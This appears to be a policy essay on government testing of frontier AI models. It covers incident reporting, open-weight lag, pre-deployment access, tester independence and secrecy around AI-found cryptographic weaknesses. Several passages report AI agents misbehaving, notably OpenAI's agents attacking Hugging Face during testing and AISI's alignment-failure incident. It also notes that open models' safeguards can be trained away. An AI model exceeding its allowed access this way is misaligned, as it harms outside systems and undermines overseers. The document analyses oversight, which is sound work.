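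Such a rule could produce more reports than a small office can read. Aviation offers a partial answer, since its analysts look for patterns in safety reports and don't investigate every one. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report safety problems confidentially to a system that NASA runs, and regulators usually waive penalties for unintentional violations reported promptly. California also accepts confidential reports, but only for critical incidents and summaries of internal risk assessments, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

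Public records can add to official ones. For example, anyone can read the AI Incident Database's entry on the Hugging Face attack, *Incident 1604*. But the entry depends on what the companies have disclosed, so a database like this can't reveal an accident that a developer keeps quiet.

Governments also need reports of misuse, because tests before release cannot count actual attacks. Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined. The comparison is uncertain, because investigators may not recognise AI's part in some attacks and may have become better at looking for it.

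Testers should also retest a model when people start using it differently. In its December 2025 trends report, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that people were increasingly trusting AI agents with high-stakes work such as transferring assets. A model that passed its tests without access to money can do more damage once a customer connects it to a bank account. AISI has studied 177,000 tools made for AI agents to see what the agents do. A government could use such evidence to decide which models to retest, since it can't repeat every test after every update.

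### Open models and the shrinking warning period

Open-weight models make pre-release checks less effective because a government can delay one company's model without stopping another developer from publishing a similar one. Users can also often remove an open model's safeguards by training it further.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimated that open models trailed closed ones in cyber ability by six to seven months. AISI's estimate is four to seven months, and the lower figure would leave defenders with much less time.

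In the timeline above, an open model with the same cyber skills would appear between 1 September and 1 December on AISI's estimate, or between 1 November and 1 December on Epoch AI's. A government that first examined the closed model on 1 April would have five to eight months to prepare, while one that examined it on 1 January would have eight to eleven. Earlier access would lengthen the warning by roughly 40% to 60% without delaying the release.

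The warning would be less useful if the next open model had skills that no closed model had shown first. These estimates also describe the best open models in one field, so they don't show when a model that helps with biological weapons might become available.

Developers can try to make an open model safer by removing dangerous material from its training data. AISI tested this with models that work on proteins and found that it was effective and did little damage to their other abilities, but that further training could undo it. Limiting access to specialised biological tools may not work for long either. AISI has tested whether coding agents can rebuild such tools from published papers. If they can, people could get around a restriction on the originals.

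### What earlier notice would cost

The proposals for earlier checks differ in how much a company would have to reveal. A notice that a large training run has begun, which the EU already requires in some cases, reveals very little. Testing snapshots of a model during training could expose unfinished methods as well as the model's abilities. Continuous access to a company's internal use of its AI systems would reveal still more, including what research it is pursuing and what the systems contribute to it.

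Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting this information, because a leaked training method could help a competitor or a foreign government. Anthropic's redactions show how reluctant a company can be to reveal the details even to an outsider it has hired. But those details may be what an assessor most needs to judge whether AI is speeding up AI research.

Testing on the company's premises would avoid making another copy of the model. METR's investigators worked inside OpenAI between 29 and 31 July and returned twice in August, according to METR (2026). OpenAI gave them more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts, and supplied a fuller set after they pointed out gaps. This arrangement is promising for government inspectors, but OpenAI had asked METR to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and June.

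Delay is harder to avoid. If a developer introduces a new internal model every 120 days and stops work for a 30-day review each time, each cycle takes 150 days and the developer completes 20% fewer models a year. It would lose much less time if it could keep working during the review, but then it might build the next model before officials understood the current one.

Accidents cause delays too. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports Sam Altman saying that the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause model training. That week, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the American government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They presumably expected this to hinder their own work somewhat and thought it worthwhile.

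A sensible first step would be for companies to send officials a short confidential notice before using a new frontier model internally. The notice could state how capable the company expects the model to be, what systems it can reach and how staff will monitor it. Officials could then send testers to the few most concerning models instead of delaying them all. This would still depend on the company's honesty, and if testers found a serious problem, an institute such as AISI could only ask the company to stop using the model.

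## Must companies be compelled and results published?

AISI has tested dozens of models, many before release, without a legal right to see any of them. It lost access in September 2026, largely because of the American government. For nearly three years before that, the main worry had been that a company might refuse to provide it.

### Access by consent

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, at the start of that month. Only American organisations could use it. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had never before bypassed the institute (AISI) ahead of a release. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same week, so skipping the institute's testing looked at first like one company's decision.

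On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models, and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model that comes out". AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra only three weeks earlier, so either American agencies had already finished testing that model or the policy was newer than the official implied.

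The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the gap between the two news reports. AISI's access to Anthropic's newest models was in doubt for at least five weeks, counting from the release of Mythos 5.1. By the time of the reversal, the three models launched on 22 September had been out for 19 days. AISI could test the public versions, as any customer could, but too late to find faults before release.

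AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, so the arrangement survived. But the reversal allows companies to share their models without requiring them to, and Washington could ask again. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) had already described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

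A British law on access would have been of limited use. It would most naturally cover models offered in Britain, and Anthropic did not offer Mythos 5.1 there. A broader law would have forced Anthropic to disobey either Britain or its own government, and it would probably have obeyed its own. The EU has the power to demand access to a model, but it could face the same problem. A law would have been more useful for the models launched on 22 September, because Britain could have threatened to keep them off its market.

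British ministers have shown little interest in such a law. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra described AISI's work as research and said existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to the reply published in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*. That approach suits a medical chatbot, which has a medical regulator, but doesn't help with an unreleased model, which has no point of use outside the company.

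The European Commission is assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to its formal requests, and these may soon provide better evidence on whether companies need to be compelled. If the replies contain serious facts that the companies left out of their voluntary documents, it will be hard to argue that goodwill is enough. But if AISI learns more than this by talking to the companies' engineers, there will be reason to worry that legal powers make companies more guarded.

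### The cryptography disclosure

Supporters of voluntary arrangements got their best example on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

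The government had given a first hint three days earlier, when the NSA and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The companies say the weaknesses they disclosed do not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography.

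Britain's NCSC confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was "new" and "valid". Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said it had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The NCSC learned of one of the companies' most important findings this way even though AISI has agreements with both.

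The companies behaved well, as far as outsiders can tell. They looked for a danger before releasing their models, reported it, and gave defenders time to act. Both plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

One good disclosure can't show how many other findings a company has kept to itself. Suppose a company makes n serious discoveries and reports each one with probability q. The chance that the public hears of at least one is

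1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a company makes ten discoveries and reports each with a probability q of only 20%, the chance that it reports at least one is still about 89%. A company that kept most of its discoveries secret would therefore very probably have a good disclosure to cite. Estimating q requires access to the full list of discoveries, or at least a random sample from the company's internal records.

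This finding was also unusually easy to report. The weaknesses lay in mathematics that the whole industry uses, so nobody could blame Anthropic or OpenAI for them. The discovery also showed how capable the companies' models were. A company has much less reason to volunteer that its own agents are misbehaving. For example, the public learned about OpenAI's agents only after they attacked Hugging Face.

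Outsiders can't check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly" either, because the dates are secret. The US government presumably can.

How the government responds to one disclosure may affect whether companies make another. On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on AI companies' cryptography research, as carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The agency has already stopped such research at the companies, according to Soghoian's summary of the Reuters report in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026). It has also proposed that researchers hold security clearances and give it a "first look" at any findings. A leaked attack on common encryption could do enormous damage, so there is a case for these measures. But a company that volunteers a discovery and then loses the right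 to continue the research has less reason to look for the next one.

### Independence from politicians and companies

A government tester may have little protection. CAISSI, the American testing centre, has a budget of only $10 million a year. Running a single test 3,000 times would use about 5% of that if each run cost the median for GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on AISI's hardest cyber range.

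The centre lost two directors between April and July and still had no permanent leader in November. The head of NIST was also serving as its acting director.

In October, The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Six months earlier, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited both men to help manage CAISSI. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, as ABC News reports.

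By then the centre had stopped publishing evaluations, and Congress had been asking why since August. The evaluations it published in July were of Chinese models, so Americans can read their government's assessments of Chinese models more easily than its assessments of American ones. The White House has not published its framework for testing American models either.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. The reporting line also creates a conflict of interest, because the White House wants to keep American companies ahead of China, and a bad result for an American model would make that harder. But no public evidence shows that anyone has changed a result, and officials may have halted publication for security reasons they have not explained.

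There are reasonable arguments for moving the centre closer to the president. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where AI decisions are made. Test results are of little use if the people who could act on them never read them. Others told the Associated Press that the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which it badly needs.

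Britain's experience partly supports them. AISI has had close links to Downing Street, and its funding has grown. It has also continued to publish its work, including a detailed account of its own failures, so being close to political leaders doesn't necessarily stop a tester from publishing.

AISI has been less attentive to Parliament. In September Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to AISI's director that it had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when members would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). This may have been only poor administration, but MPs can't judge whether ministers are interfering with AISI's work if they can't question its staff.

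A tester free of political control could still depend on the companies. AISI and CAISI may both hesitate to offend developers whose consent they need. OpenAI has urged American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. It may want a competent tester, or it may prefer a voluntary centre to a regulator with the power to fine it. A legal right of access and funding from sources other than developers would both reduce testers' dependence on the companies.

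One possible model for a testing institute is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that it could criticise the department freely. The board can't write safety rules, but it publishes its findings and recommendations, and the department must formally reply to them. A testing institute like this could stay out of regulation and still make it awkward for a government to ignore a bad result.

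CAISI could do much to rebut its critics by publishing an unfavourable evaluation of a leading American model while its officials answer to the White House. A larger budget would also support the case for closeness. A leak showing that officials had softened a draft would weaken that case, as would another year without published results.

### How much to publish

Governments and companies have used several degrees of openness in 2026, and each gives outsiders and attackers something different:

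| What is shared | Example | What outsiders can verify | What attackers could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | AISI's account of its July incident | Whether the evidence supports the conclusions | Usable methods, if the weakness still exists |
| Summary | The companies' statement on cryptography | Who stands behind the claim, but not whether it is true | A hint about where to look |
| Notice to affected parties | AISI's warning to GitHub and its users | Recipients can check their own systems, but the public can check nothing | Little, unless a recipient leaks it |
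| Classified result | The finding that the US shared with the NCSC | Only that an official vouches for it | Little, unless someone steals it |

Full reports let other experts find mistakes. AISI followed its report on the July incident with a study of the models' behaviour, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), and Anthropic did its own analysis. The two analyses disagree about newer models, which outsiders know only because both organisations published their work. Publishing carried fairly little risk because AISI had already tightened its controls.

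Anthropic was similarly open about earlier cryptographic findings. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected a system in use, so other researchers could examine the work without endangering anyone. The December weaknesses were in algorithms that people rely on every day, which is a good reason to withhold the methods.

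Secrecy also caused confusion. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts said on 3 December that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Two days later, the companies confirmed that their models had found real weaknesses. Both statements can be true, but a bank's security team would have struggled to know what to do. Soghoian, a privacy and security specialist, fears that organisations will panic and rush upgrades that take important systems offline.

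People also began to work out the secret. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256, a widely used form of elliptic-curve encryption, was "broken". According to Soghoian, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda formed a similar suspicion by studying which algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out. This is a basic difficulty with secret warnings, because defenders need to know what to replace, and attackers can use the same instructions to look for the weakness.

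Even if the rumour is right, a "broken" method can still be impractical to attack. The best publicly known attack on P-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If a new attack needed only 2¹¹⁰, it would be about 260,000 times faster, and cryptographers would call the method broken. But a computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would still need about 41 million years. If officials had published a rough estimate of the effort required, defenders could have judged the urgency without learning how the attack works. Publishing it would still have carried some risk, because rivals could have learned from the estimate how much there was to find.

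The method may not stay secret for long anyway. Open models trail closed ones by months in hacking tests. That is only a rough guide to mathematical research, but other developers could plausibly find the same weaknesses well before 2030. Britain doesn't aim to have its highest-priority systems using post-quantum cryptography until the end of that year, four years from now. Spies can also record encrypted messages now and read them once they have a working attack.

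Who holds the secret also matters. The NSA protects American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, so it can have a reason to leave a weakness unfixed. Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, and wants NIST, which sets the civilian standards, to speak to the public. Briefing more people would increase the risk of a leak, but a few trusted outsiders could tell the public whether the official account was accurate, because neither the companies nor the NSA can convincingly vouch for themselves.

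A company could also let outsiders check its account later. On the day it made a discovery, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the written finding, which would reveal nothing about the contents. Once the weakness no longer mattered, it could release the document, and anyone could check it against the fingerprint and confirm that the company had known by that date. Government testers could do the same with classified results. The method wouldn't expose a discovery that nobody had fingerprinted, but it would help outsiders test a claim that a company had acted "promptly".

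For most evaluations, a sensible default would be to warn affected parties first and publish the full report once they have fixed the problem. Some dangers, such as a working recipe for a pathogen, have no fix, and for those a summary checked by outsiders with security clearance may be the most that a government can safely release. The case for secrecy would be stronger if investigators traced real attacks to published evaluations. It has little support so far from the AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC described in November, which exploited only weaknesses that were already known. If another laboratory independently found the December weaknesses while most organisations were still waiting to learn which systems to replace, that would strengthen the case for openness.
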